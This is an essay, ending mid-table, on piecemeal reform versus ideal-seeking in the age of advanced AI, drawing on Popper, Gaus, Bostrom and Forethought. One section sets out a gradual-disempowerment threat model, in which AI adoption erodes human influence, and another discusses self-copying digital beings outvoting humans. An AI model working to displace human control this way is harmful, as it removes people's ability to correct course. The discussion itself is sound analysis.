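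The compounding stops if society loses everything. Suppose society improves by 1% a year but also faces a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that reduces its value to nothing. Its expected value after a year is 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 times what it was, so on average there is no progress, and the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. A protopian therefore has to watch for the worst possible outcome as well as the next small improvement. Kelly believes that prohibitions only postpone a technology and that people learn to steer it by using it. Learning through use has worked for many technologies, but it would be a poor way to learn about one that might kill everyone.

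The physicist David Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, made the most ambitious version of the case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that problems are inevitable but soluble. Every solution brings new problems, and nobody can describe a perfect society because nobody knows what people will learn later. But with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything that the laws of physics allow. A society that tried to stay the same would stop learning and eventually meet a problem it could not solve.

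Deutsch's view supports the piecemeal method but rejects stopping once today's problems are gone. It also includes a long-term aim, to keep knowledge growing and preserve people's freedom to criticise, which goes beyond taking the most urgent problem first. The difficulty is that a problem may be soluble in principle and still do its damage before anyone finds the solution.

### Problems that come in groups

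Alexander accepts much of Popper's case against utopias but thinks Popper overlooked an option between fixing one institution and rebuilding all of society. Solving some problems makes others better or worse, so it makes sense to plan for them together. Alexander calls this "multifaceted social engineering". His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal during the Depression and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both governments had a picture of the society they wanted but didn't try to plan every detail.

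Like MacAskill, he compares piecemeal reform to hill-climbing. The reformer usually ends up on a nearby hill, where every small step leads down. To reach a higher hill, a society may have to change several policies together and put up with things getting worse for a while.

Popper might have accepted much of the New Deal. His list of piecemeal reforms includes unemployment insurance and budgets designed to prevent depressions, and Roosevelt's government introduced unemployment insurance and spent heavily on public works. The disagreement is about doing so many things at once. Popper's objection has some force here, because economists still argue about which parts of the New Deal helped the recovery. There is also a political risk in accepting a plan that makes things worse before they get better. If the plan is failing, the government can claim that the decline is temporary, and for a while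 nobody can prove it wrong.

Even so, Alexander is right that some problems need a joint plan. Advanced AI looks like one of them, since the pace of its development affects both the search for cures and the risk of catastrophe. If separate departments handled medicine and the control of AI, each could do its job well without anyone weighing the benefit of cures against the risk of catastrophe.

### The charge of distraction

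Many critics of the AI industry want to focus on present problems for a more practical reason. They think talk of superintelligence and extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made one of the fullest versions of this charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the hope of a technological utopia has driven the race to build artificial general intelligence. They say the companies in this race exploit workers, use people's data without consent and concentrate power. They also argue that companies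 can avoid answering for what their products do now by promising to protect humanity from a future AI.

They also argue on engineering grounds that developers should build well-defined tools for specific tasks, because developers can test whether such a tool is safe for its purpose, which they can't do for a system intended for everything.

Gebru and Torres are complaining about money and power at least as much as attention, and their complaint is serious. But where an idea came from does not determine whether it is true, and some of the people most worried about extinction, such as Aguirre, also want narrow tools. The engineering argument is good but not decisive, because people can test a general model in a particular job, as the clinics in Nairobi did.

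Others worry more about what policymakers neglect. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract from nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks and the sexual exploitation of children. It adds that the fears of rich countries attract investment at the expense of poorer ones, where people are already suffering. Kenya, for instance, had serious trouble with online misinformation even before large language models.

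*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims about cause and effect that these charges depend on. One claim is that warnings of extinction have increased hype and investment in AI. To show that this distracts from present harm, a critic would need evidence that the warnings caused the increase and that the increase took something away from work on present harm. A simpler explanation for the increase is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

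*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in all, on whether such warnings change what the public worries about. The researchers, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

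Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm. In the later studies they also rated how likely each kind was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
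|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

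If the warnings distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second study fell. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), and the rating rose slightly in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction made people a little more worried about immediate harm. People in the third study also considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm.

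Participants expected existential and immediate harms to have about the same impact if they happened, which is odd if they were thinking of the death of everyone on Earth. The ratings may reflect general alarm more than careful comparison.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harm, but they cannot show what happens to funding or legislation. Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harm. To settle this, researchers would have to track grants and laws over several years. They might find that funding work on extinction reduced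 the money for work on bias, or that public alarm about AI increased funding for both.

The two concerns may also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does today can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. A country where few people trust the news, for instance, would probably cope worse with a pandemic.

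Present harms may also be easier to campaign on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction had not led to sustained action. A campaigner who is mainly worried about extinction might therefore do well to start with jobs, although a law that protected jobs would not necessarily make a dangerous AI system safer.

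## When does fixing one problem at a time go wrong?

Reforms interact, so a law that protects jobs can make a later law on AI safety easier or harder to pass, and more or less effective. If reforms never affected one another, a society could tackle its problems in any order and add up the gains. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, grants that solving problems one by one would then be the perfect approach.

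Two reforms that each do good alone may do harm together. In Barrett's example, a country that offers generous welfare and also opens its borders might attract more people than its welfare system can support. The order of reforms can matter too. If the country opened its borders first, voters might turn against generous welfare. A reform can also create a group that profits from it and blocks the next one, or it can cause a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did in the United States.

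### How small steps can stop too soon

MacAskill and Alexander compare piecemeal reform to hill-climbing, which stops at a local optimum. Every small change from that point makes things worse, though a better state may exist further away. In MIT Physics' *Good Enough Versus Even Better*, the physicist Frank Wilczek gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard. He thinks people would be better off with the Dvorak layout, but they have built their habits and devices around QWERTY, so switching would be painful.

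Imagine a government considering three school reforms: better textbooks, a new exam, and retraining teachers for that exam. In the table, 1 means a reform is in place and 0 means it is not.

| Textbooks | Exam | Retraining | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

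Introducing the new exam alone does harm because teachers don't know how to prepare pupils for it, and retraining teachers alone wastes their time because the old exam is still in use. A government that always takes the best single step will therefore buy the textbooks and reach 60. It will stop there because adding either of the other reforms alone would lower the score to 55, so it will never find out that all three together would raise it to 100.

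If the reforms did not interact, stopping would be right. The textbooks add 10 points and the other two reforms subtract 5 each, so all three would be worth 50 + 10 − 5 − 5 = 50. The other 50 points come from how the reforms interact.

The government could escape by considering two changes at a time, but this quickly becomes difficult as the number of institutions grows. Scott Page, a social scientist who studies complex systems, points out that a society with twenty institutions has 190 pairs to consider. If four have to change together, there are 4,845 possible groups.

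It may also be wrong about the distant state. Suppose that the full set of reforms might turn out to be worth 30 instead of 100, and that the government could not go back. If *p* is the chance that it is worth 100, then leaving 60 pays on average only when

100*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 60

This requires *p* to be above 3/7, or about 43%, even if the government ignores the bad years on the way. If failure would leave the schools worth nothing, *p* must be above 60%. But if the government can return to 60 after a failure, even a fairly small chance of reaching 100 may justify the attempt, because it risks only a few bad years.

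At a 40% chance of success, changing every school at once gives an average of 58, worse than staying at 60. If the government could first test the reforms in a few schools, it would extend them only if they worked, and the average would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. Popper's advice to test reforms on a small scale still holds when single reforms fail on their own, as long as the trial includes all the reforms that depend on one another.

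### Gaus and "The Choice"

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus studied a harder case of this problem than the schools, one in which the best available improvement leads away from the ideal.

In his later reply to critics, Gaus borrows a simple model from Page. A society can leave decisions about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs each to markets, officials or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. In the model's current society, officials provide public goods and markets do the rest. Someone who favours democratic socialism gives this society 50 for justice. She gives 100 to her ideal, which uses markets for private goods and votes for everything else.

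She could start by putting public goods to a vote. This would make society more like her ideal, but if the rich can buy influence over the vote, the score might fall to 40. Or she could let officials set incomes, which might raise the score to 60. But that would take society further from her ideal, because experts would control the economy and she wants voters to control it.

Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice", in which a society has to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal in another direction. He shows that the dilemma becomes almost unavoidable as a society's institutions become more numerous and more connected. The mathematics comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of genes. When each gene affects an organism's fitness independently, there is a single fitness peak, and small improvements always lead to it. As more genes affect one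 another, more peaks appear. If every gene affects every other, changing one can raise or lower fitness by almost any amount.

Gaus argues against utopianism, even though a society can avoid getting stuck on a lower peak only if it knows where the highest one is. People know a good deal about societies similar to their own but very little about very different ones, so they are likely to be wrong about which society is ideal. Their idea of the ideal may also change as they learn: "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes". A society that gives up sure improvements to pursue an ideal may therefore end up less just and no nearer to anything its people still want.

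Barrett adds that mistakes accumulate. A prediction of two reforms' combined effect can be wrong about either reform or about how they interact. If a plan depends on ten independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Most ideal societies differ from the present one in far more than ten ways.

Gaus's remedy is the Open Society, where people with very different ideas of justice share some basic rules and learn from one another's experiments. Someone who sees the options differently may notice a good step that everyone else has missed. In his example, someone who regarded officials setting incomes as halfway between markets and votes would see that reform as a step towards the ideal, and would no longer face the dilemma. But the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that a diverse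 society may see more of the possibilities but disagree about what it is looking for.

### Where the scores come from

The landscape model takes a score for every society as given. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, objects that this hides the reasoning people use to decide that one society is more just than another. Gaus explains at length why people may lack the facts to score a distant society, but says little about how they should turn the facts into a score.

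Wiens also argues that the Open Society is itself an ideal. Gaus assumes deep disagreement and limited foresight, compares ways of organising a society under those conditions, and concludes that one kind is best. Wiens finds the same form of argument in John Rawls and Robert Nozick, two philosophers who did propose ideals. Wiens describes his remarks as a caution rather than a criticism, because every model must leave something out.

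Gaus replied that Wiens's account only ranks the available societies and leaves out how similar they are. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a reform leads towards the ideal or away from it. He also pointed out that even the highest-ranked society may not be good, and a ranking alone cannot show whether it is.

Wiens's objection matters a great deal for the future of AI because people disagree about the scores as much as about the facts. The model can show that a society might get stuck in a world without disease, poverty or war, but not whether that world is worth 95 or 20 out of 100, and so not whether getting stuck there would be a serious loss.

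### A simulated race

In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used a simulation to try to estimate how often small steps get stuck and how much value is lost when they do. They arranged 1,089 imaginary societies on a square grid, with similar ones next to each other. A computer assigned each society a value, creating one ideal and up to 18 lesser peaks.

Problem-solvers look at the eight neighbouring societies and move to the best, stopping when none is better than their current one. Ideal-seekers consider only the three neighbours closest to the ideal and move to the best of those, even if it is worse than their current one. The researchers ran each strategy 1.25 million times on open grids. They then made between 3% and 39% of the societies impossible to enter and ran each strategy another 16.25 million times.

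| Result | Problem-solvers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal on an open grid | 35% | 100% |
| Reached the ideal with obstacles | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value of failures with obstacles, relative to the ideal | 56% | 37% |
| Steps that made things worse with obstacles | 0% | 19% |
| Finished below their starting value with obstacles | 0% | 6% |

Problem-solvers usually missed the ideal, but on the open grid they still finished with an average of 73% of its value. Ideal-seekers did better on average, but their failures were worse. When about a third of the societies were impossible to enter, only 39% of ideal-seekers reached the ideal, and 13% ended up worse off than they began. If each step takes a generation, even some of the successful routes would leave several generations worse off.

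Hankins and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation favors ideal-seekers. The ideal never moves, and ideal-seekers know exactly where it is, whereas Gaus's main worry was that people don't know where the ideal is or whether it will move. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a step causes extinction. The percentages depend on how the researchers built the grid, so they are no guide to the odds in a real society. But they make the trade-off clearer and show that getting stuck need not be a disaster.

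### What advanced AI adds

MacAskill doubts that the piecemeal method would work with superintelligence, partly because so many problems would arise at once. If governments changed their policies on medicine, jobs, weapons and the control of AI in the same year, they would struggle to tell which change had caused which result. Popper made the same objection to rebuilding a whole society, though here nobody would have chosen to change everything at once.

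There would also be little time to learn. Suppose officials need five years to find out whether a reform works, and technology is moving ten times as fast as before. By the time they find out, society will have been through fifty years' worth of technological change, and the answer may no longer apply. AI could analyse the results faster, but it couldn't speed up results that depend on children growing up or voters changing their minds.

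Some steps would also be irreversible. A government can repeal a school reform, but it may be unable to take power back from a group that controls an AI-run army. In the schools example, removing the option to repeal raised the necessary chance of success to 43%, and a failure here could be much worse than the loss of 30 in that example.

These changes make distant ideals less reliable too. Page observes that new technology changes how well different societies would work, so a society that was once ideal may become a poor place to live. A detailed plan for the world after superintelligence would depend on predictions about minds and machines that nobody has seen. Fast progress is at least as good a reason to doubt such plans as it is to doubt the piecemeal method.

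MacAskill's own example is the speed of AI development. In Forethought's essay on viatopia, he asks whether society should accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He says we can't answer this using protopianism alone, or if we do, we may favour quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

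This argument seems too hasty, because a protopian can treat both disease and the risk of an AI catastrophe as problems and ask which is more urgent. Bostrom makes this kind of comparison when he calculates how long it would be best to delay advanced AI, and he does so without any picture of an ideal society. His results depend heavily on the inputs, but a viatopian has to choose those inputs too.

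MacAskill's worry has more force when nobody has identified the danger. A protopian looks for problems that people already recognise or can at least foresee, so she may have no reason to slow down to gain wisdom if nobody can name the mistake it would prevent. She may also underrate a danger that comes from many solutions combined rather than from any single one.

### When every step helps and people still lose control

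*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future through a long series of changes that each seemed sensible, even if no AI system seized power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread its ideas. People who are needed can bargain, strike, refuse to fight or take their money elsewhere.

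AI could gradually weaken companies' and governments' dependence on people. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its customers get lower prices. A government uses AI to collect taxes and run the police, and public services improve. People turn to AI for news, art and company because they enjoy it. Anyone who refuses risks falling behind a competitor. After enough of these steps, companies and governments can do without most people, who may still have the right to vote but have much less influence.

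The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can press governments for favourable laws, and a government that taxes those companies has less need to please its citizens. AI-produced media might then persuade people that this is normal.

Steps that are each sensible on their own can add up to a loss. Suppose that each time a company automates, it gains 3 units of value and everyone else loses a total of 5, mostly because their bargaining power weakens. Automating is worthwhile for each company, but society loses 2 units each time, or 200 units if 100 companies do it.

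Unlike getting stuck on a low hill, this can leave society worse off than when it began, because the people taking each step count their own gains and leave out the effect on everyone's control. The government in the schools example stopped at 60, which was still better than the 50 it started with. Wiens's question about where the scores come from matters here because a government that measured only incomes and health might see improvement every year until it was too late to change course.

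Critics have objected that people with AI systems that really act in their interests would not be so helpless. These people could ask their systems to watch for a loss of control and suggest ways to prevent it, and voters could act while they still had influence. People who own shares in AI companies would also keep some economic power without working.

The objection is good, but it doesn't remove the danger. Shares protect only the people who own them, and a warning may not help a company that would go bankrupt if it alone stopped automating, or a country that fears its neighbour's army. Someone would have to get all of them to hold back, and the warning would have to come while ordinary people could still insist that they do. The experience of oil states suggests that timing matters. Some governments that live on oil money need little tax from their citizens and largely ignore them. Norway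 remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil was found.

Nobody has yet observed the whole process, so gradual disempowerment is still an argument about how institutions behave rather than a measured trend. But it gives piecemeal reformers a reason to check, before each step, whether people could still reverse that step afterwards.

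Barrett suggests a more general version of this check. He wants societies to become "better at getting better", which means trying many reforms, keeping those that work and dropping the rest. Voters could authorise experiments and judge them afterwards, and different regions could try different policies at once. Sometimes a society should accept a smaller improvement now to learn more or keep its ability to change. Barrett thinks societies can do this without knowing what perfect institutions would look like, because people can find and fix particular obstacles to learning, such as a group rich enough to block any reform that threatens it.

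### Would the advice be any different?

A protopian who accepted Barrett's advice would sound a lot like a viatopian. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill listed things that would help a society whatever its goals, including abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. In January 2026, a reader called Simon commented that protopians would probably work on the same things, and asked for examples where the two views would lead to different actions.

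Fixing one problem at a time doesn't have to mean accepting permanent solutions. A protopian might sign a permanent treaty dividing up the resources of space because it would end a present dispute, while a viatopian would want the treaty to expire in case later generations had better ideas. But Popper wanted reforms that people could undo, so a careful protopian would ask for an expiry date too.

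Viatopians and protopians are more likely to disagree about delaying superintelligence when no particular danger justifies the delay. Suppose developers had made superintelligence safe enough that waiting would no longer reduce the risk of catastrophe. A viatopian might still want to wait a few years so that people could think about what kind of future they wanted. A protopian would probably refuse, because people would die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence could cure.

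A second exchange that year was about whether to aim for the best futures at all. Rafael, a reader of the *Better Futures* essays, raised the question with Fin Moorhouse, who wrote some of them with MacAskill. Rafael accepted that near-best futures are probably rare and hard to reach, but noted that the essays are pessimistic about reaching them even if people try. He compared society to a ship and asked why people shouldn't concentrate on improving the ship and settle for a very good, stable local optimum that they had a fair chance of reaching.

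Moorhouse agreed that the plan most likely to lead to a great future might be a bad plan overall, for instance if it meant giving a few people enormous power and hoping they used it well. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, a plan with a 10% chance of a future worth 1 and a 90% chance of one worth 0.1 has an expected value of 0.19. A plan that guaranteed 0.3 would be better, even though it would have no chance of a great future. Moorhouse said that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and that even the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right one if it relied on a very unlikely outcome.

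Moorhouse hoped that aiming for great futures and steadily improving on the likely ones would in practice lead to "quite similar and compatible courses", and noted that concentrated power looks bad for both. Rafael replied by recommending Gaus's account of The Choice, in which the nearest improvement and the best outcome lie in opposite directions. Moorhouse is probably right about concentrated power, since it threatens people now and also makes later mistakes harder to correct. His hope is much less likely to hold for postponing cures to give people time to think.

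## What could still be wrong with a world that had solved today's problems?

Postponing cures to give people time to think makes sense only if there would still be something important to get right after the cures arrived. To look for it, we can examine common-sense utopia, the most attractive version of a world without today's problems. Its hundred billion people are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, they can also live on Earth or beyond it and choose among many different cultures, and science keeps advancing without endangering the world.

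This description should satisfy someone with the outlook that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism". Easygoing liberals want people to live as they choose, and don't much mind how that is, so abundance and freedom seem to them to be nearly all that a good future needs. People who think a good life requires faith or traditional customs may disagree, because a rich and free society could lose both. Even easygoing liberals might have doubts, because the inhabitants could find that they had nothing worthwhile to do, or could be content while their society did something terribly wrong.

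### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers the worry that people would have nothing to do in what he calls a "solved world". In such a world, people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, so nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. People can also reshape human nature, including their own moods and desires.

Advanced AI could make people redundant in much more than paid work. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* under the same title, explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow" from "deep" redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and look after their families. Bostrom thinks a society could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools and customs teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and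 conversation. Under deep redundancy, machines are also better at the things people now do for themselves.

Much of what people do in their free time has a practical purpose. A woman who runs to stay fit may enjoy running, but she might stay in on a wet morning if tiny machines could condition her body while she slept. A man learning Spanish might stop studying if AI could edit the language into his brain. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares such practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. Having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth gives a day some structure, and he wonders what would hold people's lives together without these needs.

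Advanced AI could displace people even from parenting, which they do out of love. Suppose an AI nanny is better at teaching a child to read and never loses its temper. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes Bostrom's uncomfortable conclusion that "D.I.Y. parenting" would then always do the child some harm. Parents who loved their children would therefore have a reason to leave most of the parenting to the AI.

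The argument assumes that children need good care and that it doesn't matter who provides it. But if being looked after by its own parents is part of what is good for a child, even the most skilled nanny cannot provide that. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman suggests that when a need is small, as with changing a nappy rather than curing a fatal disease, the value of helping someone yourself may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. He considers the question hard, and adds that parents could still love their children even if Bostrom were right.

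### People who already do without work

Nobody has lived in a solved world, but plenty of people already live without a job or without needing one. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, review the research on them. (All four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build the AI in question.)

In several American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working, although the average prize in one of the American studies was worth $7.2 million in 2026 dollars. In Sweden, many winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or reduced their hours instead of quitting.

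Retired people mostly do well too. One study found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70% of them, dipped and then recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. It included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which may have made the results look better. People who retired because of poor health or a layoff did much worse than those who chose to. Losing a job can be even worse. After Danish plants closed, the workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher twenty years later, despite Denmark's strong welfare system.

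Chan and colleagues conclude that it matters a lot whether people choose to stop working, and that money alone would not replace what they get from a job. They also find that older people benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week. So Bostrom is probably right that a society could manage shallow redundancy if people had an income and some say in the change. But retirement seems to cause some mental decline, which people might have to make an effort to avoid.

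The research provides much less evidence about deep redundancy. Volunteers usually help people who need help, and they benefit more when they feel appreciated, but in a solved world nobody would need a food bank. Lottery winners may also stay in their jobs partly because their work is useful to someone. If so, their behaviour is a reason to worry about a world where no human work is useful.

Some mathematicians are already considering a small version of this problem. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of their profession, one speaker wants to assume that people capable of deep, extended thought will mostly have richer lives than others. If so, universities would have a reason to keep training mathematicians. The other speaker sees a tension between this assumption and the idea of a solved world, where people might have other ways to cultivate deep thought.

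### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom is optimistic about life in a solved world. The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, and each later ring adds something more.

Pleasure could be far greater than anything people feel now, and Bostrom suspects that those who sneer at it might change their minds if they tried it. People could also take pleasure in something worthwhile, such as great art or a scientific truth, and AI could improve their minds so that they appreciated it more fully. If some activities are valuable for their own sake, people could do those too. And they could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole herself with a club, even though it would be easier by hand, so no machine can achieve it for her.

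Finally, other people can give us reasons to do things ourselves. If a bride wants her sister to write the wedding speech herself, the sister has a real reason to do so, because a speech written by an AI wouldn't be what the bride asked for. Traditions can also give people such reasons, since a community that built robots to perform its rituals would hardly be keeping them up. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent problems now hide these values, just as the sun hides the stars.

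*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats these replies as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. It doubts that some of the replies would still hold in a solved world. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each person would lift, a weightlifting contest would be dull. If a superintelligence had established which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. The essay prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where machines would not rescue people, so a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die.

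The doubt about sport seems too strong. Most people who run a marathon know they won't win, and many could predict their time fairly well. They want to find out what the run is like and to have done it. A solved world might ruin professional weightlifting without ruining many people's hobbies.

People in a solved world might lack meaningful lives. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. But people in a solved world could not produce anything that machines wouldn't produce anyway. Bostrom asks in reply why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough. Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in a solved world, but he points out that Bostrom does not defend that theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss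 of meaning.

Lederman accepts that people would lose something real if their work were no longer needed, because meeting other people's needs makes a person's own life go better. He compares this loss to the disappearance of dialects in Val Camonica, an Alpine valley. People can reasonably grieve for the dialects, but even the old do not want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He also thinks it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it removed the chance to be a hero.

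That seems right. A decent doctor would not keep patients ill to give her own life meaning, and the possible loss of purpose is likewise a poor reason to leave today's problems unsolved. It is a better reason to think about what people will do once those problems are solved.

### Danaher's utopia of games

The lawyer and philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is more enthusiastic about the end of work. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always recognise, and that society should hurry to replace it. He is much more worried about machines taking over the rest of life. They could deprive people of achievements, make the world harder to understand and monopolise people's attention. They could also manipulate people, and leave them passively receiving benefits instead of changing anything themselves.

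People could resist by merging with machines to keep up with them. Danaher calls this the cyborg utopia. According to a review in the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects it because people would become too dependent on technology and would still have to spend their lives working. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people spend their time playing games and exploring virtual worlds.

Bostrom offers games as one of several replies, while for Danaher they are almost the whole answer. Games deal quite well with the loss of achievement but do little about manipulation. Whoever runs a virtual world could influence its players more easily than anyone can influence people outside it, and people who have been skilfully manipulated may be quite happy.

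### Wrongs that nobody notices

A society can also do serious wrong without most of its members realising it, as past societies did with slavery and the subjugation of women. Forethought says these practices came from moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources, so greater wealth alone might not have ended them.

The same may be true now. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could outweigh most or all of the improvement in human lives over recent centuries. People who think abortion is killing can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides, and those who think distant strangers matter as much as neighbours can point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases. Some of these views contradict each other, so they can't all be right, but the present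 world is free of any great moral wrong only if all of them are mistaken.

Common-sense utopia would already have dealt with several of these problems, since it has no poverty and very little animal suffering. It also differs from slave societies, where slaves often knew that they were suffering and tried to escape. If everyone in common-sense utopia is happy and free, a great wrong would have to involve beings that cannot complain or do not want to, or the loss of something that nobody misses. The history of slavery is therefore weaker evidence about common-sense utopia than it first appears, though it does show that people can be badly wrong about who counts.

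### Digital beings as property or as voters

That mistake is most likely to involve digital beings. There could be far more of them than humans, and it may be very hard to tell which of them have feelings.

Suppose their owners can do whatever they like with them, as people now can with software. Common-sense utopia includes little suffering among "non-biological beings", so suppose also that the owners are kind and the digital beings enjoy their work. Forethought describes several ways in which this could still be seriously wrong:

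- The digital beings might have much worse lives than their owners could easily have given them.
- If death is bad in itself, a company might cause a huge number of deaths by switching them off or altering them heavily.
- It might be wrong to own anyone whose interests matter, even someone who is content.
- The inequality between humans and digital beings might be unjust.

A company might start a digital assistant each morning and delete it each night. The assistant enjoys its day and has no wish to continue. Someone who cares only about how lives feel might object only that its day could have been better. But someone who thinks death harms even those who don't fear it might believe the company is killing the assistant every night. The assistant's contentment can't show which view is right, because the company could have designed it to be content.

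Giving digital beings full rights might go wrong too. Humans take about twenty years to raise a new voter, but a digital being might copy itself in minutes. If a million digital citizens doubled their number every month, they would outnumber the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia in 17 months and could then outvote them on everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if human values are especially important, almost everything worthwhile might be lost. Someone who doesn't give human values that importance might think the majority should govern, even if it is digital.

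A society could choose among many arrangements between owning digital beings and giving them equal votes, such as protecting them from harm without giving them a vote, or limiting copying. It would still have to decide which digital beings have interests and what it owes them, and its members may have strong motives to get this wrong. People who profit from digital workers will find it convenient to believe that the workers are mere tools, and the AI systems they consult may have learned to agree with them. People could also make the opposite mistake and give up much of their power or wealth to machines that feel nothing.

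*Deep Utopia* deliberately sets aside the question of how to treat digital minds. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that this is one of the main difficulties on the way to a solved world, along with controlling AI and preventing its misuse, and that the book skips all three to ask what would come next. Arena Magazine objects that in a world where people can change anything, most inhabitants would be quite unlike present humans, so a book about human purpose leaves out most of the population.

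### What makes a life go well

A society could also treat everyone equally and still give them the wrong kind of life. Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing, or what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists think only the quality of conscious experience matters, so a life goes well if it contains much pleasure and little suffering. Preference-satisfaction theorists think a life goes well if the person gets what they want, although they disagree about which wants count. Objective-list theorists think things such as knowledge, friendship and appreciating beauty also make a life better, whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

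Today these theories usually support the same choices. Curing someone's malaria makes her feel better, gives her something she wants, and lets her study and see her friends. A government can therefore improve health and education without deciding which theory is true. But this overlap depends on what people happen to be like. A society that could design new minds could create some in which pleasure, friendship and getting what one wants don't go together. The table compares three populations it might create.

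| Imagined population | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beings in constant bliss, with no knowledge or friends | Excellent | Depends on what they want | Poor |
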